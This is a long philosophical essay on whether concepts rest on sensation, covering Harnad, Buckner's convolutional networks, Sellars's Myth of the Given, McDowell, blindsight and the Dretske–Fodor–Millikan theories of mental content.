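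Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats his theorem as the same type of relativity that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated with emeralds. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. The date makes "grue" seem more complicated than "green", but someone who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

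In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson rightly calls it absurd to conclude that all things are equally alike, and sets out several ways to avoid that conclusion. One can question what the proof, or its interpretation, assumes about infinity. One can also deny that every predicate picks out a property, so that *yellow* is a property and *blorn* isn't, or deny that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties. Hume would probably have chosen the last, since he thought that blue simply resembles green more than it resembles scarlet. But none of these replies explains how a creature comes to perceive the resemblances that matter. Even if some properties are special, the creature still needs a way to respond to those and not to others.

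### Harnad on weighting features

Harnad answers that no sensory system treats all features equally. An animal detects only some features, and shape and colour affect it more than position or the number of feathers. If yellow has a large weight and being on the left has a small one, the two ducklings will look more like each other than like the swanlet. The theorem still holds, but it applies only when every feature has the same weight.

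Harnad takes abstraction to be this selection. He uses a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a man named Funes, who can't forget anything after a fall from a horse. Funes doesn't understand why people use the same name for a dog when they see it a little later from a different position. Borges lets Funes speak, but Harnad argues that a man who really could not ignore any differences would recognise nothing, and so could not speak. In *There is no Concrete*, Harnad (2003) concludes that every category is abstract, since recognising anything again means ignoring how this occasion differs from others. If so, the empiricists needed abstraction at step 2, and not just when they reached red or triangles.

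Some of the weights are innate. Harnad describes a pigeon that has learned to peck one key for black and another for white. When an experimenter shows it greys, its responses shift gradually from one key to the other. With blue and green, they shift much more abruptly at the boundary, because the colour-vision system makes two blues look more alike than a blue and a green that are just as far apart in wavelength. Psychologists call this effect categorical perception. Harnad thinks natural selection set the weights in this case, since ancestors who could distinguish colours quickly and accurately left more offspring.

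Other weights come from learning. People who sort newborn chicks by sex are said to need years of practice, with an expert correcting their mistakes, and they often can't explain how they do it. Irving Biederman and a colleague analysed the chicks' undersides by computer and found features that distinguish males from females. Biederman showed these features to a group of novices, who could soon sort chicks at a level that normally takes months to reach. The expert's skill therefore depended on ordinary visible features that she could not name.

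Learning can also change how similar things look. In an experiment that Harnad reports, people learned to sort textures into two categories. When the task was hard, textures in the same category became harder to tell apart after training. Textures in different categories became somewhat easier to tell apart, though this change fell just short of statistical significance. When the task was easy, textures in the same category did not become harder to tell apart. This partly reverses step 3, where the empiricists held that we group things because they look similar, since learning to group things can make them look similar.

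Harnad also discusses an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If we compare all the images that tables or boomerangs project onto the eye, we may find nothing they share, so leaving out the differences would leave nothing. Harnad replies that we do sort tables correctly, so what reaches our senses must contain enough information to sort them by. This seems right, but the basis for sorting might be a long list of alternatives joined by "or", a structure Locke overlooked, rather than one common feature.

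Feature weights explain sorting much better than they explain understanding. If a man learned to sort chicks perfectly into two boxes without knowing that the boxes were for males and females, "left box" would be only a label to him.

### Abstraction in neural networks

Harnad suggests that artificial neural networks could show how a system finds the right features. In one example, a network received L-shaped figures, some with a longer vertical arm, some with a longer horizontal arm and some with arms about equal. Each figure produced a pattern of activity in the network's inner units. The network learned to sort the figures into these three groups from feedback on its errors. Afterwards, the patterns within each group were closer together than before, and the groups were further apart. The people who learned the textures showed the same kind of change.

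The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a more ambitious claim for deep convolutional networks, which are designed mainly to recognise images. In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), he uses them to answer the old complaint that empiricists never explained how abstraction works. These networks have many layers, which typically alternate between two operations. Convolution applies a small filter at every place in an image, and the filter responds strongly wherever a certain pattern appears, such as a vertical edge. Pooling takes the strongest of several neighbouring responses, so its output is high if the edge is at any of those places. The next filters respond to combinations of edges, and further pooling discards small differences in where those combinations occur. After many layers, the network can give much the same response to a chair seen from the front and from the side.

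Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction", because the network repeatedly transforms its representations until they are less sensitive to irrelevant variation. He thinks it helps reconcile Locke with Berkeley and Hume. The later layers can represent what many triangles have in common without containing a picture of an impossible triangle. A system that can also run such transformations in reverse could produce an image of a particular triangle when needed, which would give empiricists a mechanism for moving both from examples to general categories and back.

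This is progress on step 3, because a convolutional network can learn to group two chairs without first noticing that they resemble each other. It therefore avoids the regress that Sellars found in association. Pooling also provides something like the "or" that Locke lacked, since a pooled unit covers several alternatives without showing any one of them. But the unit responds only to a fixed set of alternatives, so it lacks the concept *or*, just as a NOT gate lacks the concept *not*.

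Engineers trained many of the best-known networks of this type on photographs that people had already labelled. Those people had the concepts, and their labels determined which similarities the networks learned to weight. A critic can say that such a network got its general terms from the labellers rather than abstracting them from sensory input. The criticism is weaker for networks that learn from unlabelled images, and a child also learns partly from other people's corrections. Still, success with labelled photographs can't show that the sensory input was enough by itself.

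Buckner's mechanism doesn't require the network to feel anything. The network takes in a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour, and its weights group these inputs whether or not the system has a sensation of red. If he is right about how abstraction works, sorting things into general kinds doesn't depend on the felt character that the empiricists put in step 2.

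## Whether sentience can be the base for sapience

If Buckner is right, a network can form general categories without feeling anything. Human understanding, or even all understanding, might still rest on sensation, which could mean several things. The *justification claim* is that a sensation can by itself give someone a reason for a belief. For example, a sensation of red entitles her to believe that something is red. The *necessity claim* is that nobody could have concepts without having sensations. The *origin claim* is that concepts develop out of sensations, either in each child or over the evolution of a species.

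These claims are independent of one another. Sensations could be necessary for having concepts without justifying any belief, just as eating is necessary for proving theorems but is not a step in any proof. Concepts could also have developed out of sensations even if they might have arisen in some other way. Feathers, for example, probably kept the ancestors of birds warm before they helped them fly, but bats fly without feathers. A philosopher can therefore reject the claim that sensations justify beliefs and keep the other two. Sellars's essay is consistent with both, although it can look like an attack on sensation as such.

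### The inconsistent triad

In the first half of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that someone who sees a tomato, or hallucinates one, is directly aware of a red patch, which they called a sense datum. They hoped that knowledge of sense data could be the foundation for everything else people know about the world.

Sellars first points out that a red patch is a particular, while what people know are facts, such as the fact that the patch is red. Sensing a patch therefore doesn't seem to be knowing anything. A theorist can stipulate that someone "knows" a patch whenever she knows some fact about it without inference, much as people say they know John or the President. But the theorist has then defined sensing the patch in terms of knowing the fact, so he can't also use sensing to explain that knowledge.

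He then sets out three claims that the classical theorists were inclined to accept:

- A. Anyone who senses a red sense datum knows, without inference, that it is red.
- B. People do not have to learn to sense things.
- C. People have to learn to know that something is of a certain kind.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. Take a newborn baby looking at a red ball. If A and B are true, she can already sense red, and so knows that something is red without having learned to know such things, which contradicts C. If B and C are true, she senses red but doesn't yet know that anything is red, so A is false. If A and C are true, she can't yet know that anything is red, so she can't sense red until she learns to, and B is false.

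Each way out has a drawback. Someone who gives up B has to say that a newborn senses nothing until she has acquired some concepts, so he no longer means by "sensing" what other people mean when they talk about itches, tickles and afterimages. Someone who gives up C has to credit babies with an inborn ability to know that things belong to kinds, which empiricists are reluctant to do because it puts general ideas before experience. Someone who gives up A can keep both ordinary sensations and learned concepts, but he can no longer treat sensation as the foundation of knowledge. Sensing red may still be necessary for seeing that something is red, but it is not itself knowledge.

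Sellars gives up A. Giving up C may be more attractive now than in 1956, because many psychologists think evolution has equipped babies with some categories. For example, newborns tend to look longer at faces than at other patterns. But this shows an inborn disposition to respond to faces, while C is about *knowing that* something is a face. Still, the triad alone doesn't rule out inborn knowledge of this kind. It refutes the classical theory only if we accept the empiricists' view that classifying has to be learned.

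Sellars also explains why anyone believed A. People sometimes seem to see a red triangle when there is none, and a natural explanation is that they are in the same inner state that a real one would normally produce. Babies and animals can presumably be in such states too. Philosophers combined this reasonable idea with a search for knowledge that could not be mistaken. Seeing that a tomato is red didn't qualify, because people who seem to see this are occasionally mistaken, and they can't tell from the experience when they are. Sensations looked safer, since it makes no sense to call a sensation of red mistaken. Sellars replies that it then makes no sense to call the sensation correct either. For example, a toothache can't be wrong, but that is because it isn't a claim about the world, not because it is an especially reliable belief.

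### The Myth of the Given

Sense data are only one version of the Given. According to *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, few people who finish Sellars's essay could say what all the versions have in common. One passage in Sellars comes close to a definition of the Given, describing a supposed layer of facts that a person can know without inference and without knowing anything else, and that ultimately settle all disputes about the world. Sellars allows that people can know things without inference, but he rejects the idea that they could do so without knowing anything else.

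Suppose a gardener looks at a lawn and says, "This is green." Sellars argues that her words express knowledge only if they have some authority and she recognises that authority. They have it if other people can infer from a report like hers that something green is there. A parrot's squawk could have the same authority. But to recognise that authority, the gardener must know that such reports are reliable signs of green things in the kind of light she is standing in. She therefore can't know by looking that the lawn is green unless she also knows this general fact.

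It then seems that nobody could begin to know anything by observation, because the gardener's evidence that her reports are reliable would have to come from earlier observations, which would have required the same general knowledge. Sellars answers that she only has to remember *now* that various leaves and apples were green when she called them green, even if she did not know it at the time. As a small child, she merely had a habit of saying "green" in front of green things, and she came to know that they had been green only after she had learned much more.

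This answer stops the regress, but it relies on a very strict requirement. A three-year-old seems to know that the grass is green, though she probably has no opinion about how reliable her reports are. One could drop the requirement and still reject the Given, because the child's report already depends on other things she understands, such as that green things are not red.

Sellars still thinks that empirical knowledge has a basis in observation. Observations support general beliefs, but they also depend on those beliefs for their authority. In his view, empirical knowledge is rational because it is "a self-correcting enterprise" in which people can question any claim, though not all of them at once.

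### The tie shop

A defender of the Given could start from a more cautious claim. The gardener may be wrong about whether the lawn is green, but she can hardly be wrong that it looks green to her. Perhaps people understand "looks green" first, and "is green" just means "looks green to normal people in normal light".

Sellars uses the story of John the tie seller to rule this out. Before his shop gets electric lighting, John has only seen ties in good light, and he simply says what colour they are. After the lighting is installed, his neighbour Jim takes a "green" tie outside and shows him that it is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, but admits that this would be a strange kind of change. He protests that they both *saw* that the tie was green, and Jim answers that nobody can see what isn't so. For a while, John suppresses his first impulse in the shop and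 says that the tie is blue. He infers this from what he knows about the lighting rather than seeing it. He only later learns to say that the tie looks green.

On Sellars's analysis, someone who says that John *sees* that a tie is green attributes to John's experience the claim that the tie is green, and endorses that claim herself. If she says that the tie *looks* green to John, she attributes the same claim but does not endorse it. In both cases she needs the concept of being green to say what the claim is, so nobody can have the concept of looking green without the concept of being green.

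The analysis also explains how a tie can look red without looking any particular shade of red. A person can believe that the obelisk Cleopatra's Needle is tall without believing it is any particular height, and the claim in an experience can be equally unspecific. If the look of the tie were an inner patch of colour, it would presumably have an exact shade.

Sellars accepts that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to standard observers in standard conditions, and that this is necessarily true. But he denies that it defines "red", because "standard conditions" just means conditions in which things look the colour they are. John has to know which conditions these are, so he needs concepts of daylight, lamps and other coloured things. Sellars concludes that nobody can have the concept *green* without "a whole battery of concepts". John can acquire the habits behind these concepts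 one at a time, but he has none of the concepts until he has acquired enough of the habits.

Sellars's tie shop example is a good argument about the *concept* of looking green, but it doesn't show that nothing could look green to a creature without concepts. A baby can't judge that a ball looks red, but it may look red to her if "looks" describes how her experience feels rather than what she is inclined to claim. Sellars can accept this, since he thinks that babies have sensations. The example counts against the justification claim because it shows that reports about how things look depend on reports about how they are. It doesn't show whether people need sensations to acquire the concept of green.

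### What Sellars keeps of sensation

When John sees a green tie, and when a blue one merely looks green to him, his experience includes the claim that the tie is green. The two experiences also share something else, since he could make that claim with his eyes shut. Sellars calls this the descriptive content of the experience, and he tells another story to explain how people came to have a concept of it.

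Sellars imagines people who can talk about public objects and about one another's thoughts, but who have no words for sensations. A genius named Jones wonders why a person can seem to see a red triangle when there isn't one. He suggests that objects acting on the eyes normally produce an inner state, called an impression, and that the same state sometimes occurs without the object. He models the impression of a red triangle on a red, triangular wafer inside the perceiver, except that nothing inside her is literally red or triangular. The model applies only to how impressions resemble and differ from one another. For example, an impression of red is more like one of orange than one of green, just as a tomato is closer in colour to an orange than to a lettuce.

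Jones then trains his friends to say "I have the impression of a red triangle" whenever his theory implies that they have one, and eventually they can do this without working it out. They had impressions before Jones proposed his theory, much as gases consisted of molecules before anyone had thought of molecules. But they couldn't notice an impression *as* an impression, because Sellars holds that a person needs the concept of a thing to notice it as a thing of that sort. On this account, people have sensations from early in life but only come to know about them much later.

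In *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, deVries (2011) defends this account partly by distinguishing two kinds of perceptual error. A man who misjudges the colour of a tie because he glanced at it too quickly can correct himself by looking again, but a man who hallucinates a red ball may already be looking as carefully as anyone could. We need sensations to explain the second error, and it would be odd if they occurred only in people who are hallucinating. Sensations also need not hide the world from us, just as we can see a garden through a window and normally notice the glass only when it is dirty.

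Sellars's favourite example was a pink ice cube. If a man seems to see one, something pink and cubic is in some way present to him, and not merely because he is thinking of it, which he could do in the dark. According to deVries, sensations also help explain what people can observe. We can see the cube's pinkness and feel its coldness, but we can't see, feel or smell its tendency to melt.

This bears on the claim that sapience requires sentience, at least for creatures like us, though it doesn't make a sensation a reason for a belief. In a footnote, deVries reports an argument by David Forman that a child can learn which of her colour reports are reliable only if she responds to her own earlier sensory states. She needn't treat these states as evidence, or even know she has them. But the argument seems to require only that something in the child preserves a trace of how green things affected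 her. It is harder to see why that trace must come from a state that felt like anything.

### Brandom's silence about sensation

Brandom keeps Sellars's account of concepts but makes almost no use of his account of sensations, relying instead on responsive dispositions. As deVries points out, these don't imply sentience, since iron has them too. Brandom can still distinguish perception from rusting, because perception leads to a belief and rusting doesn't. DeVries thinks this is not enough, and that Brandom is mistaken if he hopes talk of dispositions will free him from the need to explain sentience.

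DeVries and Coates make the same complaint in *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*. They say that a sensory component distinguishes experiencing the world from merely thinking about it. Suppose the thought "There's a green tie here" simply popped into John's head whenever he stood in front of one. He would be right every time and could defend what he said, but he would not be seeing the tie as other people do.

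DeVries and Coates also think that Brandom misreads Sellars's story of the tie shop. Brandom puts "The apple over there is red" in a series with "The apple over there looks red" and "It looks as though there were a red apple over there", and says that the speaker endorses less each time. Sellars's own series begins with *seeing* that something is red. The different starting point matters because "The apple is red" describes only an apple, while "I see that the apple is red" and "The apple looks red to me" also describe an experience. A difference in how much a speaker endorses can't show that people need the concept of being red before they can have the concept of looking red. DeVries and Coates think people need the concept of being red first because seeing and looking are more complex notions, which both involve an experience that contains a claim about how things are.

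Brandom also suggests that a person who says "It looks green" isn't really making a claim, which would explain why she can hardly be wrong. But a psychology student who says that a line looks bent under certain conditions can be wrong. A walker can give "That alley looks dangerous" as a reason to take another street, and her friend can reply that he has been that way many times without trouble. I think deVries and Coates are right to infer that such statements are claims, and that people often use them to report their experiences.

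These are good objections to Brandom's theory of perception and his reading of Sellars, but they weaken his theory of concepts less. He could admit that human observers have sensations, but hold that any other state would do equally well if it reliably led people to make the right claims. To refute this, his critics would have to show that nobody could have concepts without sensations. DeVries argues only that sensations are part of our best account of how people in fact observe things.

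### McDowell on human experience

John McDowell thinks that Sellars made sensation too independent of thought. If a sensation is only a cause, it can't help justify a belief about the world, and McDowell once called Sellars's sensations "idle wheels". He holds instead that concepts are already at work in an adult's sensory experience. When someone looks at a green tie in daylight, their experience presents them with the fact that the tie is green. Seeing that it is green gives them a reason to believe it, so they don't have to get from a bare sensation to a judgement.

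According to deVries, McDowell denies that this is the Given again, because a thing is Given only if someone could know it without having learned anything, and John had to learn to see that ties are green. Nobody has to learn to sense, but for McDowell mere sensing does not justify John's belief. He can therefore agree with Sellars in giving up A and still hold that experience justifies beliefs.

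McDowell doesn't deny that people have sensations of pink. He thinks we get the notion of such a sensation by starting with the experience of, say, a pink cube and leaving out part of it. DeVries compares this to analysing the motion of a ball into three components at right angles. The analysis is correct, but three separate forces need not be pushing the ball.

If sensations are only abstractions, hallucinations become hard to explain. On deVries's reading, McDowell thinks that concepts shape sensory consciousness only when a person perceives correctly, and that in a hallucination concepts only seem to shape it. deVries finds this as strange as a clay that people could mould only into beautiful forms. Another objection is that people can see many more shades than they have concepts for. This objection depends on how finely perception represents things.

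McDowell's view is also hard to combine with the origin claim. He describes the aboutness of sensation as a "vestigial" form of the aboutness of thought. DeVries objects that a vestige is a remnant of something earlier, whereas animals had sensations long before anyone had thoughts, so sensation looks more like a forerunner of thought. McDowell can say that an adult's sensory life differs from a dog's throughout, and that children acquire this sensory life by growing up among people who speak a language. From this we know roughly when the change happens, but deVries also wants to know what happens inside the child, and he thinks scientists can investigate this only if sensations have effects of their own.

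### Hanna and Sachs on skills without concepts

The philosopher Robert Hanna argues that thought has a nonconceptual base, which can also justify beliefs. He agrees that unstructured sensations could not be such a base. But he holds that perception also has a kind of content that depends on where the perceiver is and how she can move, and that she can have this content without using concepts. Adults share the capacity for it with infants and nonhuman animals, and Hanna thinks conceptual thought grows out of it. He takes this view from Kant, who remarked that someone who sees his first tree does not know what he is seeing.

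To show that there is nonconceptual content, Hanna imagines a speaker who explains that all bachelors are males and all males are animals, so all bachelors are animals. While he talks, he turns one hand clockwise and the other anticlockwise, as his listener sees them. Hanna reasons that the listener needs her concepts to follow the argument, so she must be using some other capacity to see the hands clearly. This isn't convincing, because people can apparently use concepts for two things at once. If the speaker had hooks instead of hands, she would probably notice and still follow the argument.

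Hanna's account of how perception justifies belief doesn't depend on this example. He says that a perceiver has a "grip" on the things around her. A woman reaching for a cup, for instance, has a grip on where it is before she forms any judgement about it. According to Hanna, this grip can give her a reason to believe the cup is there, even though she doesn't infer the belief from anything. He admits that a grip doesn't guarantee success, but he thinks a belief can be justified without that guarantee. In an Ames room, which is built crooked but looks rectangular from one spot, a person can perceive perfectly well and still be fooled.

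Sellars would ask what makes the woman's grip a reason for her belief, and not just a cause of it. Perhaps it is a reason because it has usually guided her hand to the right place. But if she has to know this, her belief depends on general knowledge, as the gardener's did. If she doesn't, it is unclear how her grip differs from that of a well-made robot arm. Hanna would answer that the woman is conscious of her grip without thinking about it. This distinguishes her from the arm, but it doesn't explain how being conscious of something makes it a reason.

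Others describe animal sentience as a skill with its own norms, without requiring it to justify beliefs. *Sentience and Sapience* (Sachs, 2017) links Sellars with enactive cognitive science, which treats perception as something a creature does with its body. Sachs takes sentience and sapience to be structures that philosophers posit to explain experience, and that must also exist among causes and effects. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of a book by Sachs describes what he calls "habitual normativity". Its norms lie in the bodily habits with which a perceiver approaches things, so she has to answer to the world as well as to other people.

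A cat that misjudges a jump, for example, may land badly and crouch lower the next time. Like a dog that swallows a plastic bone, it has failed by its own standard. This makes the origin claim more plausible, because a child who can already correct her reach has something to build on when she learns to correct her words. But learning to correct words is still a large step, because a bad landing gives the cat at most a reason to jump differently and doesn't count for or against any claim.

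If "sentience" here means only responsiveness, a creature could perhaps be sentient without feeling anything. So those who trace sapience back to animal skill have not shown that it comes from feeling.

### Blindsight

People with blindsight can respond correctly to things they have no experience of seeing. In the early 1970s, surgeons removed part of the right visual cortex of a man known as D.B., which left him blind in most of the left half of his visual field. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues then showed him things in the blind area and urged him to guess. D.B. could point fairly accurately to where a light had been. If the figures were large enough, he could also tell a vertical line from a horizontal one, and an X from an O. He insisted that he saw nothing and was only guessing, and he was astonished to learn how well he had done.

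D.B. had the concept *vertical* and, when made to answer, had a reliable disposition to apply it to the right lines. This is awkward for Brandom's view of "looks", on which people say "It looks green" just to express a disposition to call something green, without endorsing that claim. D.B. was disposed to answer "vertical" and didn't endorse the answer, so on this view he should have been willing to say that the line looked vertical, but he denied that he saw anything.

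Brandom could reply that D.B. had no disposition to say anything until someone pressed him. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that he finds himself thinking there is an X on his left. Such a patient would have both the disposition and the concepts, but it still seems wrong to say that anything would *look* like an X to him. If so, deVries and Coates are right that Brandom's account of ordinary seeing leaves something out.

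D.B.'s case doesn't clearly support the justification claim. His answers were reliable, but he wasn't entitled to believe that a line was vertical, and this could be because he lacked a visual experience or because he didn't know that his reports were reliable, which Sellars requires of the gardener. Once Weiskrantz had told him his results, he could have reasoned that the line was probably vertical because he was inclined to say "vertical". He would then have had a good reason for his belief without seeing any more than before.

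D.B. may have experienced something. When the experimenters pressed him, he sometimes spoke of a feeling that a figure was smooth or jagged. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight have weak conscious vision that they hesitate to call seeing. Even if D.B. experienced nothing, he might have had sensations of the lines in Sellars's sense, because deVries notes that sensory states, as Sellars understands them, can occur without being conscious.

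Even if D.B. had no sensation of the lines in any sense, the necessity claim could still be true. He had seen normally before the operation and could still see on his right, so he may well have needed visual experience to learn what "vertical" means. His case shows at most that someone who already has a concept can apply it correctly without a visual experience of the thing. A counterexample would be a thinker who had never had any sensations. No human patient is like that, though some people think a machine could be.

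## What a discriminating system represents

D.B. could be wrong about a line he didn't see, because he had the concept *vertical* and might apply it to a horizontal line. It is less clear whether a system without concepts can be wrong about anything. A frog flicks its tongue at a passing fly, but also at an air-gun pellet. It may take the pellet for a fly, or it may respond to both without mistaking one for the other, as iron rusts in both fog and rain.

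Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have tried to explain what makes a physical state about something without appealing to meaning, intention or concepts. Brandom's *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality* (2001) treats Fred Dretske, Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan as the paradigms of this work. They want to explain original content, which a state has independently of how anyone uses or interprets it. A column of mercury in a glass tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, depending on how people use it, so its content is not original. The same is true of a thermostat, whose states are about the temperature only because an engineer gave it that job.

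The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. In the frog, a brain state R sets off the snap. Flies and pellets both cause R, so on this theory R means *fly or pellet*, and the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Anything else that caused R would also become part of what R means, so R could never be wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

The theory also doesn't determine which link in the causal chain a state represents. When a woman sees a red apple, its surface reflects light, the light forms a pattern on her retina, and the pattern causes a state of her brain. The surface, the light and the pattern all help cause that state, but she sees an apple across the room and walks over to pick it up. A theory of content should explain why her state is about the apple's surface and not about the light or the pattern.

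### Dretske on information

Dretske began with the sense in which smoke means fire. The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives his 1981 definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. The second condition means that nobody gets information from a signal about something she already knew. For the simplest systems, which know nothing, Dretske leaves k out. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, calls information in this sense perfectly objective, and thinks it has the kind of aboutness that an analysis of cognition needs.

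The probability has to be 1 only under certain background conditions. In one of Dretske's examples, the doorbells in a neighbourhood ring only when a person presses them, so a ring carries the information that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels would ring them too, and a ring would no longer carry this information, even when a person had pressed the bell.

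Information of this kind can't be false, but representations can, so a state can carry information about F without representing F. Dretske therefore added that a state represents F if it has the *function* of indicating F. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can misrepresent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he thought a state could acquire such a function through learning, when conditioning makes the state cause a movement because it indicates F.

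This account would give Brandom's parrot a state about red. Training gave some state in the bird control over its squawk because that state indicated red things, so the bird is wrong when it squawks at a green cushion at dusk. But Fodor objected that training doesn't settle what a creature has learned. If the trainer had brought out the cushion at dusk on the last day of training, the parrot would have squawked at it then too, so we could equally say that it had learned to detect whatever is red or green-at-dusk. The trainer meant it to learn *red*, but a theory of original content can't appeal to what the trainer meant. Dretske could reply that the trainer would have withheld the nut, which is a fact about rewards, not meanings. What the parrot learned would then depend partly on how the trainer would have responded in a situation that never arose.

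The frog raises the same difficulty. In a pond where the only small, dark, moving things are flies, R indicates both flies and small, dark, moving things, and its function could be to indicate either.

Dretske illustrated the problem of the causal chain with some ocean bacteria. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up instead and die. They seem to have made a mistake about where the oxygen is, but if the function of the magnets is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets worked perfectly.

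Dretske at first concluded that a creature can represent a distant thing determinately only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. A dog can learn to recognise its owner by her face, then by her footsteps, then by the sound of her car. No fixed list of sights and sounds covers all the ways it might come to recognise her, so its internal state represents the owner rather than the items on such a list. Barry Loewer pointed out that the dog learns no new ways after it dies, so a complete list does exist. The requirement also rules out determinate content in any perceptual system that an animal is born with. Dretske later dropped it as a condition on having content, which left him without a clear answer about the bacteria.

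### Base rates and certainty

Dretske's definition demands certainty, which few real detectors provide. Suppose a device says "yes" to 99% of the things that are y and also, wrongly, to 1% of the things that are not. Suppose too that only 1% of things are y. These are its answers for 10,000 things:

| Answer | Things that are y | Things that are not y | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
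| "yes" | 99 | 99 | 198 | 50% |
| "no" | 1 | 9,801 | 9,802 | 99.99% |

The device looks very good at detecting y, but only half of its "yes" answers are right, while almost all of its "no" answers are. Its "no" answers are therefore a far better guide to what to believe than its "yes" answers.

The two answers are equally strong evidence, however. A "yes" is 99 times as likely for a thing that is y as for one that isn't, and a "no" is 99 times as likely for a thing that isn't y as for one that is. Before the test, the odds that a thing is y are 1 to 99. A "yes" makes the odds even, and a "no" lowers them to 1 to 9,801. A "no" is more likely to be right because not-y was already so likely. Someone who said "no" every time without looking would be right in 99% of cases. A "yes" changes the probability of y much more than a "no" does, raising it from 1% to 50%.

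If half of all things were y, the device's "y" and "not-y" answers would each be right 99% of the time, even though the device hadn't changed. So even if we know how a system sorts y from not-y, we can't tell how far to trust its answers until we know how common y is where the system is used.

By Dretske's definition, the "yes" doesn't carry the information that a thing is y, and the "no" doesn't carry the information that it isn't, because 99.99% is not certainty. This seems too strict, since a hospital could reasonably send patients home after such a "no". Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought it was a mistake to require a probability of 1, but not one that was fatal to Dretske's general plan. Andrea Scarantino instead explains information by how a signal changes probabilities. On this kind of account, both answers are informative, and the "yes" changes the probabilities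 more.

Dretske insisted on certainty so that information could pass along a chain of signals. If one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that there is a fire, then the first should carry the information that there is a fire. With a lower threshold this could fail. A message that passed through 100 relays, each with an independent 99% chance of copying it correctly, would arrive without an error only about 37% of the time. But perhaps this just shows that information is gradually lost as people or devices pass it on, as happens with rumours and photocopies.

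Requiring certainty also creates a problem for the part of his theory that explains error. Selection can't favour a state for indicating y unless the state did indicate y during selection. If indicating requires certainty, the state must never have occurred without y during that time. Selection could therefore never give the device in the table the function of indicating y, however useful the device was.

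### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem without appealing to functions. Suppose that a woman has a brain state X, which dogs usually cause but which foxes cause in bad light. We want to say that X means *dog*. On Fodor's theory it does, if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. Anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, while dogs don't depend on these other causes in the same way.
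3. This dependence holds at a single time and isn't just a matter of how the connections arose.

If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would too, because they caused it only when she mistook them for dogs. But if she learned to recognise foxes, they would stop causing X while dogs still caused it. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier. Without that condition, salivation would wrongly count as meaning *food*.

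In the frog's case, if all flies turned white, they would no longer cause R. Pellets still would, so their power to cause R doesn't depend on flies. Flies and pellets both seem to cause R because of a more basic law that small, dark, moving things cause R. R would then mean *small, dark, moving thing*. This answer is definite, but it implies that the frog is right about the pellet, and the case was interesting because the frog seemed to be mistaken.

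The theory does worse on the causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a simplified case in which dogs cause X only by producing one particular retinal pattern. If dogs came to look different, the pattern would still cause X, but if the pattern stopped causing X, dogs would stop too. Dogs therefore depend on the pattern to cause X, and not the reverse, so the theory implies that X means the pattern rather than dogs. In real life, dogs affect us through many sights and sounds, and any one of these could stop causing X without affecting the others. No basic law then exists for the rest to depend on, so the theory implies that X has no meaning.

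Critics also point out that a well-placed electrode could cause X whether or not dogs did. And it is hard to explain why foxes would cause X only because dogs do. Fodor can't give the obvious explanation, that X means *dog* and the woman mistakes foxes for dogs, because this dependence is meant to explain what X means.

### Millikan on biological function

Millikan bases functions on natural selection. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because the noise didn't help animals survive. A heart has the function of pumping even if disease stops it from pumping properly, and even if nobody intended it to pump.

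Her theory focuses mainly on the consumer of a representation, meaning whatever uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the consumers are the nearby beavers that dive for cover. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey, which helped the frog's ancestors only when R occurred and there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that R means something like *frog food there*, so the frog is wrong about the pellet. The standard for this error comes from the history of frogs, not from a trainer.

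This view can accommodate the device in the table. A beaver loses only a little time by diving needlessly, but it may die if it ignores a real predator. The slap could therefore be a false alarm half the time and still mean *danger*, as long as it was right often enough to be worth heeding. The theory also allows not-y to be represented. If animals in a burrow have survived by relying on a guard's silence, that silence can represent the absence of danger. But the absence of R in the frog represents nothing unless some system uses it.

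Millikan's theory also seems to exclude other links in the causal chain, such as light and retinal patterns, because they don't feed the frog. Critics reply that a frog can't catch a fly unless light from the fly reaches its eye, so the light was also a condition for success. Success also required that the fly was free of disease and that no hungry crow was around. Unless we can exclude such conditions, R's meaning is absurdly detailed. Gravity and oxygen are easier to exclude, because Millikan counts only conditions that normally vary with the representation.

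Paul Pietroski pressed a different objection with a story about colour-blind creatures called the kimu. A mutation causes a few of them to enter a state, B, when they see red things, and they enjoy it. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see something red, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, B means something like *fewer snorf this way* rather than *red*, and she accepts this. Pietroski replies that if somebody planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk up to it. They might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

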